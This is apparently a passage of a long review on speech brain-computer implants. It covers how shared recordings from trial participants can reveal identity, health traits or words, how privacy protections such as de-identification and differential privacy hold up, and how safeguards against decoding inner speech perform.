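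Open data also makes research much cheaper, because groups can work on the recordings without an operating theatre or a trial. Groups in New York, Los Angeles and Shanghai have all done this with T15's sentences. Feng and colleagues compared 12 language decoders on T15's recordings, training each in three ways, and no volunteer could sit through 36 versions of the same experiment. Some of these groups' results matter directly to people with implants. The standard decoder needs about 320 gigabytes of memory, while the one built by Feghhi and colleagues needs about 10 and is slightly more accurate. A decoder of that size can run on a computer in the user's home, so users don't have to send their brain signals to a company's servers.

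I would be more careful about the claim that sharing leads to fewer implants.

Because the data are public, T12 and T15 do not have to repeat sessions for every new network, and other people do not need surgery just to test an algorithm. But the data cannot show that a decoder works in anyone else. Each contest uses recordings from one person, and both people have ALS and the same kind of array in the same part of the brain. Willett and colleagues expect datasets of at least 100,000 sentences in the near term, roughly ten times the size of T12's, all of which people with implants will have to attempt.

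The burden falls on very few people. Recording the sentences took four months for T12 and 20 for T15, when ALS makes time and energy scarce. Withdrawing also gets harder as teams build on one another's models. Zhang and colleagues started from BIT's published networks and then published their own weights, so a participant who withdrew today would have to ask two outside teams to retrain their models.

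Participants do not reliably benefit when researchers reuse their recordings. The researchers get papers, contest places and citations. T12 and T15 might get a better decoder if their own team adopts one that runs in real time.

A contest that scored entries on recordings from several people would show which methods generalise. It would also be fairer, since the field would not have to depend on one volunteer's recordings. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 phoneme decoder that Fogg and colleagues trained on six participants. Contest organisers could also send each participant a yearly list of the papers and models that used their data. This would take little work and would give people who signed a broad consent form some idea of what they had agreed to.

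## What released recordings can reveal about a person

T15's team withheld his home recordings to keep what he said in them private. Published recordings can also reveal a participant's identity, or an illness or trait that the participant never mentioned. An outsider needs different tools to extract each kind of information, so a measure that protects one kind may not protect the others.

| What leaks | What an outsider would need | Evidence from scalp EEG or MRI | Evidence from inside the skull |
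|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Background details that fit only one person, or a second recording with a name attached | Programs often pick the right person out of a small group | No identification test appears to exist, but background details can be enough |
| Condition or trait | A model trained on other people whose condition or trait is known | Models infer sex and age, sometimes very accurately | Signals track seizures and pain |
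| Words | A decoder that works on that person's electrodes | Decoders do slightly better than guessing at imagined words | Decoders are accurate for attempted speech when the person's labelled sentences are available |

### Removing names and dates

Hospital equipment often saves the patient's details in the same files as the brain signals, so de-identification starts with those files. *A Practical Workflow for Organizing Clinical Intraoperative and Long-term iEEG Data* describes how a Dutch epilepsy centre de-identifies its recordings. Staff replace each patient's name with a study number and change the date of birth to 1 January of the same year. They also delete names from the montages, which are saved settings for displaying channels. A program then processes the remaining fields. The hospital keeps a table linking study numbers to patients, and only the study's physicians and the database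 administrators can open it.

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a recording file. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, dates more precise than a year, exact ages above 89 and most places smaller than a state. It also must not know that the remaining data could identify someone. Under expert determination, someone with statistical training concludes that the risk of identification is very small, given who will receive the data and what else they could look up.

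Safe Harbor works reasonably well for a hospital with thousands of similar patients but badly for an implant trial, because the file can still include sex, diagnosis, state, year of surgery and any age below 90. Thousands of people broke a hip in California in 2023, but perhaps only one received a speech implant there. Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital not know that the remaining details could identify the patient. T15's doctors know that the press has named him, so it would be hard for them to claim that his age, diagnosis and year of surgery could not identify him.

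Recordings that cover a patient's whole hospital stay could also allow someone to reconstruct the date of the implant, according to the data statement of *Human interictal epileptiform discharges are bidirectional traveling waves echoing ictal discharges*. Columbia University's ethics committee therefore requires a signed agreement before anyone receives the raw data, but the team publicly posted processed data for each epileptic discharge.

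Expert determination takes account of context, so it should suit a small trial better. *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2019) sets out a procedure for health records. The assessor finds the details that also appear in outside sources, looks for small groups of records that share a combination of them, and considers how far the people in the dataset overlap with those in the outside sources. For T15, news reports give his age, diagnosis and surgery date, he is the only member of his group, and he appears in both the dataset and the news reports. An expert who followed the procedure would have to conclude that the data identify him.

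An expert judging whether recordings can identify someone needs to know who will receive them, but anyone can get data from a public archive. A volunteer who is unknown on the day of release may give an interview two years later that could identify them. HIPAA also allows a patient to authorise the disclosure of identifiable information. For most volunteers in small trials, asking for consent on the assumption that strangers will be able to identify them would be more honest than promising anonymity.

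### How few details single out a volunteer

Papers often publish details that could help identify a participant. *Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from ECoG Using Vision Transformers* (2025) gives the exact age, sex, diagnosis and registered trial of two people with implanted electrodes. For one of them, it adds the year of implantation and the years of recording. The trials are French, so HIPAA did not apply, but nearly all of these details could pass its Safe Harbor standard.

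The usual measure of such exposure is *k*-anonymity. A dataset is *k*-anonymous if every record matches at least *k* − 1 others on the quasi-identifiers, details that do not name anyone but that an outsider could know. Here is an invented trial with six volunteers.

| Volunteer | Details as collected | Details after coarsening |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41, man, ALS, site 1, March 2022 | 40–49, man, paralysis |
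| B | 44, man, spinal cord injury, site 2, June 2023 | 40–49, man, paralysis |
| C | 48, man, ALS, site 1, January 2024 | 40–49, man, paralysis |
| D | 52, woman, stroke, site 1, May 2021 | 50–65, woman, paralysis |
| E | 57, woman, ALS, site 3, October 2023 | 50–65, woman, paralysis |
| F | 63, woman, ALS, site 2, August 2022 | 50–65, woman, paralysis |

Every row is unique in the data as collected, so *k* is 1. Removing the implant dates, as Safe Harbor requires, leaves *k* at 1 because all six rows have different ages. After coarsening, each row matches two others, so *k* is 3. An outsider who knows that a 44-year-old man joined the trial then has a one in three chance of picking his file.

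If the team keeps the diagnosis, *k* drops back to 1, because B is the only man with a spinal cord injury and D is the only woman who had a stroke. But researchers need the diagnosis because ALS and spinal cord injury affect the nervous system differently. A second measure, *l*-diversity, counts how many different values of a sensitive detail occur within each matching group. If D, E and F all had ALS, a neighbour who knew only that a woman in her fifties had taken part would learn that she had ALS without finding out which file was hers.

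Coarsening the data doesn't help in a trial with one participant. Even in larger trials, *k* can be misleading, because the protection in ordinary datasets comes mostly from similar people outside the dataset. A brain-scan study may include only one 34-year-old left-handed woman, but thousands of others never joined it. At most a few hundred people in the world have long-term implanted BCIs, so a volunteer who is unique in the dataset is quite likely to be unique among all of them.

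Kibsgaard, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging*, measured this kind of risk in the tables of participant details that accompany brain data on OpenNeuro. They computed five measures on eight datasets with 3,662 participants. Two were *k*-anonymity and *l*-diversity, and a third shows how much each variable adds to uniqueness. The other two, SUDA and PIF, score individuals. SUDA gives high scores to people who are unique on very few variables, and PIF measures how much a person's other details reveal about a missing one.

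Two of the eight datasets each contained a person, two in 3,662 overall (about 0.05%), whom an outsider might have identified by cross-checking other sources. The team had those two datasets changed, and the other six had only minor problems. Demographic details such as age, race, income and location caused most of the risk, while clinical scores caused little. Small changes helped a lot, such as removing height from one dataset of 464 people, which cut the number of unique rows from 350 to 159.

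The low figure of 0.05% should not reassure a team running an implant trial, because the datasets were mostly scans of healthy volunteers, and two of them had 928 and 464 participants. The dataset closest to an implant trial had 39 people, 29 of them with brain tumours. For that dataset, Kibsgaard and colleagues warn that a rare condition makes a person easier to identify because fewer people share it. They also found that the scores flag many people who are in no danger. In the largest dataset, 440 of 928 people stood out on at least one of SUDA and PIF, but only six stood out on both.

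### Matching one recording to another

Somebody could also try to identify a person from the signals themselves. The method compares a de-identified recording with recordings from known people and looks for a match. If a program wrongly matches two different people at rate *f*, then a search through *N* candidates produces on average

$$\text{false matches} = N \times f$$

Suppose *f*, the chance that the program wrongly matches any one person, is 0.1%, and that the program also finds the right person. A search through a million people gives about 1,000 false matches, so the right person is one of about 1,001 matches. A search through 50 people with implants gives an average of 0.05 false matches, so a match is right about 95% of the time. The same program could therefore identify someone in a small trial even if it couldn't pick them out of a city's population.

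Scalp recordings give a realistic idea of error rates in identifying people. *BrainPhone* (2026) used four electrodes on a consumer headset to tell 20 wearers apart, with 90.9% accuracy when the wearer was speaking and 83.4% when the wearer was listening. The system wrongly matched a sample to any given other person about once in 200 times. At that rate, a search through 50 people would produce 0.25 false matches on average, and a search through a million would produce 5,000.

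Simulations show that matching a brain scan to a photograph of the same person also becomes less accurate as the number of candidates grows. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) tested scans from which software had already removed the face. The correct photograph ranked first 9.6% of the time with 157 candidates, 0.8% with 6,500 and 0.03% with 865,000. The smallest pool is the closest in size to the world's population of people with long-term implanted BCIs. The risk applies to people with implants because research teams often publish a scan to show where each electrode lies.

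All of these calculations require a second recording. The 50 candidates in the example are recordings with names attached, and no public collection of these exists. A scalp recording from a headset is not an obvious substitute, since nobody appears to have matched one to an implant recording. The second recording would have to come from a hospital, a trial team or the company that runs the device. Such collections exist. Arcot Desai, Tcheng and Morrell (2022), in *Non-linear Embedding Methods for Identifying Similar Brain Activity*, used about a million recordings from 256 epilepsy patients with a closed-loop stimulator made by their employer, NeuroPace. An employee or a thief with access to a company's named files could try to match them to published recordings.

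The second recording should also come from a different day. *Brainprints*, a study using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, points out that two halves of one session share the same equipment and background noise, which can be mistaken for a personal signature. In *Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints*, also an MEG study, accuracy fell from over 95% for two halves of one recording to 74% for separate recordings, so some personal pattern clearly lasts. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) trained scalp EEG models on another task, then used the models' internal features to tell 15 people apart in a session held back for testing, with 48.1% accuracy against 6.7% for guessing.

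No published study appears to have measured how often a program can tell people apart by recordings from inside the skull. Arcot Desai and colleagues come closest, because their method relies on the observation that a patient's activity patterns tend to repeat, while those of different patients can look very different. They could represent about 750,000 recordings from 200 patients with 2,148 examples. This makes identification plausible for the device they studied, but they were looking for patients who resembled one another and did not test identification. Penetrating arrays may behave differently because their signals shift from day to day, but fixed features of the hardware, such as which electrodes have failed, could make an array easy to recognise. If so, giving a volunteer a new code for each release would not stop anyone from linking the releases.

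### What the experts concluded in November 2026

Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, distinguish two properties that papers on "brain fingerprints" often confuse. Data allow *singling out* if they contain a pattern distinctive enough to tell one person from another, and *re-identification* if somebody can attach a name to them. A person's brain connections may be unique, but nobody can name the person from them without a list of named people's connections for comparison.

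The first author recruited researchers, who invited others. In the first round, 22 of them each listed types of brain data and rated the risk from 1 to 5. Their 51 types were reduced to 34, and two groups then rated each type separately for re-identification and singling out. Small groups met online to settle the doubtful cases. Four people discussed EEG and related signals.

They classed only one type, unaltered MRI or CT scans of the head, as identifiable, because software can reconstruct the face from them. Another 20 types were distinctive, and 13 had a low likelihood of being either. They conclude that 38% to 67% of the types could be shared with minimal restrictions. The lower figure counts the 13 low-likelihood types, and the higher one adds ten distinctive types with a borderline rating of 3 for singling out.

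Intracranial EEG received a median of 2 for re-identification and 3.5 for singling out, but the group left it out of the final classification, which covers people without visible abnormalities of the brain or skull. Pernet and colleagues suggest that such recordings could be shared with limited restrictions, depending on the patients. *Open multi-center intracranial electroencephalography dataset with task probing conscious visual perception* is more cautious, arguing that the clinical origin of these recordings calls for greater precautions than scalp EEG or functional MRI.

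The consensus is reasonable for an epilepsy patient at a large hospital whose file contains little besides signals. It is much weaker for a volunteer in an implant trial, because it depends on there being no public list that connects brains to names, and news coverage of implant trials provides much of such a list without any brain data. The ratings are also opinions about risk from researchers who mostly work with shared data, and nobody has checked the rating for intracranial EEG against an experiment.

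### Conditions and traits

To learn about a person's health or traits, an outsider needs recordings from other people whose traits they know and a model that carries over to new people, but not the person's name or a second recording.

Models that predict personal traits work fairly well on scalp EEG. *NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) used compact features that a wearable device might transmit instead of raw signals. The features distinguished cognitive states with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across categories) of 0.788. They also predicted age group at 0.789 and gender at 0.858, so they revealed gender more accurately than the cognitive states they were meant to distinguish. This matters for implants because T15's team published features and withheld the raw signals, which removes some information but may not remove what is private.

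Hiding a person's identity does not hide their traits. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compared five models that turn a scan into a list of numbers. A simple classifier could recover sex from those numbers with a balanced accuracy between 0.68 and 0.95, though nobody had trained the models to encode it. The models that made people easiest to link did not always reveal the most about sex.

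Papers on implanted recordings usually state a participant's main diagnosis, since it explains why the person has electrodes, so the risk lies in what the recordings reveal beyond what the paper mentions. *Wirelessly transmitted subthalamic nucleus signals predict endogenous pain levels in Parkinson's disease* (2025) links signals from a deep brain target to how much pain patients feel. An outsider with only a patient's signals would still need that patient's pain ratings, or evidence that the relationship holds across patients, to infer their pain.

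Seizure patterns are similar across patients to some extent. Arcot Desai and colleagues used a neural network trained on about 138,000 hand-labelled recordings to find seizures in other patients that resembled a given one. They hope doctors will use these matches to choose treatments that worked for similar patients. The same search could let an outsider guess how a patient's epilepsy will respond to treatment, something the patient may not know.

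Recordings can also reveal more about a person after release, as decoders improve. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, cite a study that decoded more than 50 kinds of mental process from functional MRI maps archived for unrelated purposes. They advise teams to plan for the decoders they expect to exist at any point while they keep the data.

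### Words

To recover what somebody was saying, an outsider needs a decoder that works on that person's electrodes. The surest way to get one is to train it on the person's own labelled sentences, which are public for T12 and T15. Their old recordings have also become steadily easier to decode.

Without such sentences, the outsider has to rely on a decoder trained on other people. One of the largest tests is a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which He and colleagues include in their review. It covered 52 patients with surface grids or depth electrodes who said 50 different words aloud. The correlation between decoded and real speech was 0.765 for patients whose brain recordings were not used to train the decoder, compared with about 0.82 for patients with grids whose recordings were. But the part of the system that produced the sound had been trained on each patient's own voice, and the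 words came from a short list, so a stranger could not do the same with an unlabelled recording of free conversation.

Scalp recordings reveal far less than implant recordings about the content of speech. In *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026), the better of two methods chose the right item 31.5% of the time on one dataset where guessing gives 20%, even after training on the same person. Of the private information that recordings can leak, the content of speech is therefore where implants are most clearly worse than headsets, and this includes, to some degree, words not spoken aloud.

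### Whether a model reveals whose data trained it

Releasing only a trained model still leaves participants open to membership inference. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, tried such an attack on scalp EEG models, and it scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tai found it much easier to read properties of the signal from the models' output. Only an attacker who already had reference recordings of people could link other recordings to them.

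An attack's score may depend on whether it counts a short window of recording or a whole person as a member. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026), a study of heart recordings, argues that testing one window at a time is not meaningful because a person's windows are so alike, and that an attack should pool all the data it has on one person. This objection applies strongly to volunteers in implant trials, because each contributes thousands of sentences.

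No one appears to have published a membership inference test on a decoder trained on implanted recordings. Such a test would matter most for large models whose training data include recordings from unnamed epilepsy patients.

### Differential privacy and the problem of one participant

Differential privacy is the strongest formal protection against such attacks. A training procedure *M* has it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible models,

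$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

As in the test for deletion, which uses the same kind of inequality, small values of ε and δ mean that the person's data had almost no effect on the model. The usual training method limits how much any one example can change the model at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide a change of that size. With data from thousands of people, the model can still learn the patterns they share while the noise hides each person's contribution.

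With one participant, there is no pattern shared across people for the model to keep. If *D* holds only T15's data, *D′* is empty, so the formula requires his decoder to resemble one trained on no data. Suppose a model trained on no data has a one-in-a-million chance of decoding his speech well. With δ at zero, training on his recordings then succeeds at most 2.7 times in a million when ε is 1, and at most about 0.3% of the time when ε is 8, which is already a weak guarantee. A 90% success rate requires an ε of at least 13.7, which allows an outcome to be 900,000 times as likely with his data as without them. These limits follow from the definition of differential privacy, so they apply to any training algorithm.

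A team could protect single sentences instead of the whole person. This would be useful because it would make it hard to tell whether one particular remark from T15's home was in the training data. But the protection weakens as sentences accumulate. With ε at 0.01 for each sentence, the guarantee for all 10,948 of his public sentences together has an ε of about 109, which is too large to protect him. How much a "differentially private" decoder protects someone therefore depends on whether the unit of protection is a sentence or a person.

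Pooling helps only if many people contribute, which is rare in implant studies. Differential privacy also covers only the people in the training data, so it does not stop a model from revealing things about a new recording. When Tai used it to train a classifier on top of existing EEG models, at ε values of 4 and 8, the signal properties stayed as readable as before.

### Keeping data at the hospital, or inventing it

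In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the updated parameters to a server, which combines them. *Personalised federated learning for Riemannian and Euclidean EEG decoding* (2026) tested a version in which sites share most of the network but keep each person's final layer local. On three scalp EEG datasets of imagined movement, one type of network was more accurate when trained this way than when trained on all the data in one place.

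In federated learning, the recordings never leave the hospital, but the updates it sends out depend on them. *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists gradient inversion among the risks, an attack that works backwards from an update to approximate the data behind it. An update from a hospital with 500 patients combines data from all of them, while an update from a trial site with one volunteer reflects that person alone. Adding noise to the updates brings back the problem of small numbers. Federated learning would still reduce the number of people who hold T15's recordings, but outsiders could no longer check published results against them.

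Synthetic data are new recordings generated by a model trained to imitate real ones. Most of the evidence about their privacy comes from images. Pernet and colleagues rated synthetic head scans of the same type as the originals at 2 for re-identification and 3 for singling out, because a generator can memorise the scans it trained on. They advise checking each generator for this before release.

A generator trained on a single volunteer's recordings poses a risk beyond memorising them. If it were trained only on T15, it would imitate his brain activity. If other teams could build a working speech decoder from the imitations, that decoder would probably work on his real recordings too, including those from his home.

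## Decoding inner speech and the safeguards against it

A decoder that worked on T15's home recordings would recover what he tried to say. Whether it could also recover what he only thought depends on how inner speech appears in the motor cortex, where his electrodes sit and which controls the muscles of speech. In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) argued that private thoughts were unlikely to reach low-level motor regions, because even deliberately imagined speech activates them only weakly.

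Kunz and colleagues tested that expectation in the 2025 study that produced the public inner speech recordings. They also had a practical motive, because attempting to speak tires people with paralysis and a decoder for inner speech could spare them the effort. But if attempted and inner speech produce similar brain activity, a device might say aloud something its user meant to keep private.

The participants were T12, T15, T16 (a 52-year-old woman who had had a brainstem stroke) and T17 (a 33-year-old man with ALS who could move only his eyes). Only the single-word experiments included all four.

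| Experiment | Participants | When the decoder ran |
|---|---|---|
| Seven single words, attempted, imagined, heard and read | T12, T15, T16, T17 | Afterwards |
| Imagined sentences, 50-word vocabulary | T12, T15, T16 | Live |
| Imagined sentences, 125,000-word vocabulary | T15, T16 | Live |
| Remembering a sequence of arrows | T12, with a weaker effect in T16 | Afterwards |
| Counting shapes, and free thought | T15, T16 | Afterwards |
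| Training a decoder to ignore inner speech | T12, T15, T16 | Afterwards |
| Keyword that unlocks the decoder | T12 | Live |

### One code for words and a separate signal for intent

In the first experiment, participants tried to say seven short words aloud, mimed them, imagined them in three different ways, heard them and read them silently. A simple classifier then predicted the word from half a second of brain activity. Chance accuracy was 14.3%. For T12, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time when she attempted the word and 72.6% when she imagined saying it. For T16, it was more accurate on words she only heard (92.1%) than on words she attempted (80.0%).

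To compare the patterns, the team turned each word into a list of 128 numbers, two from each of the 64 electrodes in an array. They subtracted the average over all seven words and correlated the results across conditions. The same word produced much the same pattern whether a participant attempted, imagined, heard or read it. The imagined patterns were smaller, and in T12's most informative region, the patterns for imagined words were about 52% as far apart as those for attempted words.

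Attempted and inner speech share the same dimensions of neural activity, so a filter that deleted the patterns of imagined words to keep them private would delete attempted words too.

Something does separate them, however. In the first experiment each condition had its own block of trials, so slow drift in the signals could have produced any difference in average activity. The team therefore ran new sessions that mixed attempted and imagined words at random. The two sets of words kept the same arrangement but sat apart, and Kunz and colleagues call the direction between them the motor-intent dimension:

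$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{c}_{\text{attempted}} - \mathbf{c}_{\text{inner}}}{\lVert \mathbf{c}_{\text{attempted}} - \mathbf{c}_{\text{inner}} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{res}} = \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

Each **c** is the average activity over all seven words in one condition, **x** is the activity in a single trial, and **x**ᵣₑₛ is what remains after removing the intent signal. With that signal removed, a classifier could still identify the word but more often confused attempted speech with imagined speech. In three participants, the gap between the two conditions was about as large as the differences between words, and in T15 it was larger. The gap was present in T17, who cannot move his mouth at all, so it does not depend on visible movement.

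Evidence from outside this group supports the same conclusion. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* links stronger activity in those areas to inner speech that feels louder. Sankaran and Chiong still regard the question as open, since most earlier studies found that the speech motor cortex becomes active enough to decode only when a person attempts to speak. They suggest that the results may differ partly because the studies' electrodes sampled different groups of neurons.

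### How well imagined sentences can be decoded

For the live tests, the team trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined sentences plus older recordings of attempted speech. Participants chose how to imagine speaking. T12 imagined moving her mouth, and T16 imagined hearing her own voice. In the large-vocabulary sessions, T15 imagined both the movements and the voice of a well-known actor.

With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rate was 14% for T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, it ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions, two with T15 and one with T16. Those sessions contained only 69 test sentences in total, so the large-vocabulary result is a small demonstration in two people. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the system was not good enough for conversation, though its accuracy and speed had since improved in unpublished trials.

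T15's 14% accuracy in the seven-word experiment shows why weak early results shouldn't be relied on. According to The New York Times, the classifier did little better than guessing at his imagined words. With more training data and a better model, his sentences became the easiest of the three to decode.

The team measured the error rates on sentences that the participants had not written themselves. In the example the team published, the prompt stayed on the screen while T16 imagined saying it. Silent reading produces similar patterns in the same regions, so reading may have helped the decoder. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* separates such cued material from messages people generate themselves, because a cue gives developers a known answer for training and scoring the decoder. Developers have no such answer for private thought.

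Decoders trained only on attempted speech also did better than chance on imagined sentences in all three people tested. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary speech implant could leak inner speech. However, the team estimated chance by pairing each decoded sentence with the wrong prompt, so a decoder that produces too many words can beat chance with an error rate above 100%, which is worse than outputting nothing. T12's decoder produced far more words than the prompts contained, many of them duplicates. Her result shows that the output was related to what she imagined, but not that anyone could have read it.

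Francis Willett, one of the study's authors, has since helped build a stronger decoder from the same recordings. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* used 500 imagined sentences from T12 and 712 from T15. Pretraining on pooled recordings helped more than pretraining on the participant's own attempted speech. This work extends the original result but does not replicate it, because the participants are the same.

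### Inner speech that nobody asked for

Participants in the sentence tests were trying to have their speech decoded. Three further experiments looked for inner speech that participants had not set out to produce.

Participant T12 saw three arrows, remembered them without being told how, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Classifiers could identify each arrow's direction with above-chance accuracy from her brain activity in the two seconds before she moved. She might have been planning hand movements, so the team added two controls. Classifiers using the same brain area did no better than chance when she saw a single arrow or had to reproduce a drawing of three lines. Decoders trained on her attempts to say the direction words also worked on the memory period. She was probably silently repeating something like "up, right, up". In T16 the effect was weaker and appeared only once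 she began to respond.

T15 and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 shapes of one kind. The team used a decoder trained on imagined sentences and restricted its output to the numbers from one to twenty. The decoded numbers rose as each trial went on, by 0.48 per position for T15 and 0.33 for T16, where perfect decoding would give a rise of 1. The same analysis of imagined sentences showed no such rise.

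Much of the decoder's success came from restricting it to numbers. With the ordinary large-vocabulary language model, it found an average of 0.45 numbers for T15 and 2.0 for T16, though the participants had at least ten shapes to count. An eavesdropper would therefore learn far more if they already knew that the person was counting.

In a test of free thought, T15 and T16 read prompts asking them either to think about something, such as song lyrics, a favourite food or a morning routine, or to clear their minds. The decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16 on prompts that called for words, compared with 5.8 and 4.6 when they tried to think of nothing. The text was largely gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. The team did not publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because nobody could tell whether it matched their thoughts. The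 public dataset lists no file for these trials.

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT who was not involved, told The New York Times that the free-thought output was "mostly garbage", and that much spontaneous thought does not consist of well-formed sentences. Christian Herff of Maastricht University took the counting result as a sign that some people do think in words. They disagree about how much people think in words, which affects how much a better implant could reveal. Better electrodes might make private thought readable as text if it is verbal but faint, but not if it is mostly nonverbal. The free-thought trials cannot settle this because there was no record of what the participants were thinking.

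*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, points out that the lack of an external record also leaves a person unable to contest a decoder's output. A language model can turn noise into a fluent sentence, and the person would have only their own word to dispute it. *Promises but Also Perils* (Lavazza, 2026) adds that even an inaccurate inference about someone's thoughts can be intrusive if others treat it as reliable.

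### Training a decoder to ignore inner speech

The first safeguard adds imagined speech to the training data for devices that decode attempted speech. Teams normally train these devices on attempted speech alone.

1. The participant works through a set of sentences twice, attempting to say them in one pass and imagining them in the other.
2. The team labels each attempted sentence with its phonemes, as usual.
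3. They label each imagined sentence with a single token that means silence.
4. They train the network on both sets together, so it learns to output words for one and nothing for the other.

The team trained ten versions of each decoder with different random starting points and tested them on 30 sentences per participant. The retrained decoders had about the same error rate as the standard ones on attempted speech, but made far fewer errors on imagined sentences, where any output other than silence counted as a failure. The motor-intent signal probably makes this possible by giving the network a way to tell two similar patterns apart.

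All of this work used saved recordings, and no participant has used a decoder trained this way. The test sentences were also of the same kind as the training sentences. Kunz and colleagues did not report how the retrained decoder behaves when someone counts or rehearses a list, the tasks in which they had found unprompted inner speech. With silence training, the user must also still attempt to speak, which removes the benefit that made inner speech attractive.

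### The keyword lock

The second safeguard is for people who want to communicate by inner speech. The decoder produces no output until the user imagines saying a password. The team chose "chitty chitty bang bang" because it is long, distinctive and rare in conversation.

1. T12 imagined sentences from the 50-word vocabulary. An asterisk in front of some of them told her to imagine the keyword first.
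2. The team labelled those trials with the keyword's phonemes followed by the sentence's phonemes, and trained the network on trials of both kinds.
3. They added the keyword to the language model as if it were one word, and set the model to treat sentences with and without it as equally likely.
4. During live use, the software suppressed all text unless the language model found the keyword.

The test had 80 trials, with 40 sentences each used once with the keyword and once without. The system behaved correctly in 79 trials (98.75%). The result comes from one person in one session.

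Kunz and colleagues do not say whether the single error was a missed keyword, which is a nuisance, or a false unlock, which exposes private speech. Suppose that false unlocks happen at the overall error rate of 1.25%, that each sentence-length stretch of inner speech is one opportunity, and that errors are independent. The chance of at least one false unlock in *N* opportunities is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.0125)^N$$

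The chance that the lock opens by mistake at least once passes one half at 56 opportunities. T15 eventually averaged 9.5 hours of home use on the days he used his system. A lock running for that long, with one opportunity a minute, would have 570 opportunities to fail and would open by mistake about seven times a day. About one day in 1,300 would pass without a mistake.

The figure of one opportunity a minute is a guess, and some people report no inner voice. The error rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03% to 6.8%. In this example, that is anywhere from one false unlock every six days to 39 a day. If the one error was a missed keyword, there were no false unlocks in 40 trials, but the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Keeping false unlocks to one a month would require a rate of about 1 in 17,000, and showing that would take roughly 51,000 trials without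 a false unlock.

Performance in everyday use could be better or worse than in this test. The language model gave the keyword a 50% probability, whereas in daily life nearly all inner speech would come without it. Lowering that probability should reduce false unlocks but cause more missed keywords. The sentences without the keyword drew on a vocabulary of only 50 words, so the test did not cover the full range of things a person might think. Each trial also had a fixed end, so the test did not show how a device should lock itself again when the user has finished.

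Sankaran, Moses and colleagues had proposed a different kind of switch, such as an attempted hand movement or a shift of gaze. Attempted hand movements produce signals that are easy to tell apart from those of speech, so a stray thought in words is less likely to trigger the switch. They suggested using the switch to stop the streaming of neural data as well as the decoding.

### What the safeguards leave exposed

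Brian Doctrow, summarising the study for the US National Institutes of Health, wrote that the strategies can prevent unintentional decoding "without sacrificing accuracy". That is a fair description of silence training on saved recordings, but it has not been established for the keyword lock. In the keyword test, T12's word error rate was 43% with a 50-word vocabulary, compared with 24% in her earlier session without a lock. The sessions were more than a year apart, so the lock may not have caused the difference.

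A more serious limit is that both safeguards control the device's output and leave the signals unchanged. To detect the keyword, the network has to process all of the user's inner speech, including everything before the keyword, and the lock only stops the resulting text from appearing. Anyone who can read the network's phoneme probabilities, or who has the saved features, can bypass the check.

Another weakness of silence training is that it requires labelled recordings of the user's inner speech. Anyone who has these recordings can replace the silence labels with the phonemes of each prompt and train a decoder for inner speech instead. Kunz and colleagues used the same set of imagined sentences for both purposes. A company that collected such recordings to protect its customers would therefore also have the best data for decoding their inner speech.

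Boccato and colleagues, an outside group, have already trained on the released inner speech recordings to improve their own decoder for attempted speech. The participants had consented to sharing, so this was not an abuse, but it shows that a team that builds a safeguard cannot control what other teams build with the data. Zhang and colleagues write that moving to inner speech will require safeguards for consent and privacy.

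For a device that decodes only attempted speech, a stronger design would check the motor-intent signal continuously and, before storing anything, discard the features from any period in which the user was not trying to speak. Anyone who later used the recordings would then have much less inner speech to decode. Nobody has tested this design, and the evidence for the signal comes from isolated words. It would not help people who communicate by inner speech, because they make no attempt to speak. They would have to depend on storage rules, such as the limits on retention and the separate permissions for attempted and silent speech that Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend. Lavazza similarly argues that someone who agrees to decoding while a device is on has not agreed to continuous recording, long-term storage or the training of other systems.

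*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) distinguishes decoding what a person is thinking from inferring traits or risks from their signals. Recordings made to decode speech could also be used to track the progress of a disease or the response to a drug, even if the decoder never produced a sentence. Silence training and keywords don't prevent such inferences, and Ienca would address them by limiting the purposes for which anyone may use the data.

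### Whether decoding needs the person's cooperation

Boccato and colleagues respond to privacy concerns with the common argument that decoding only works if the user cooperates. They say people can disrupt it with deliberate strategies such as counting silently or keeping up an inner monologue. *Seeing Without Seeing* cites the main evidence, a decoder that reconstructed language from functional MRI scans. The decoder failed both when researchers trained it on other people and when the participant resisted.

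The argument combines two kinds of cooperation, and implants weaken both. The first is providing the hours of labelled data that a decoder needs. A person in a scanner can refuse, but a volunteer in a speech trial has already provided the data, because the device does not work without it. New methods also need less data from each person, as *Seeing Without Seeing* notes, so each person has to agree to less.

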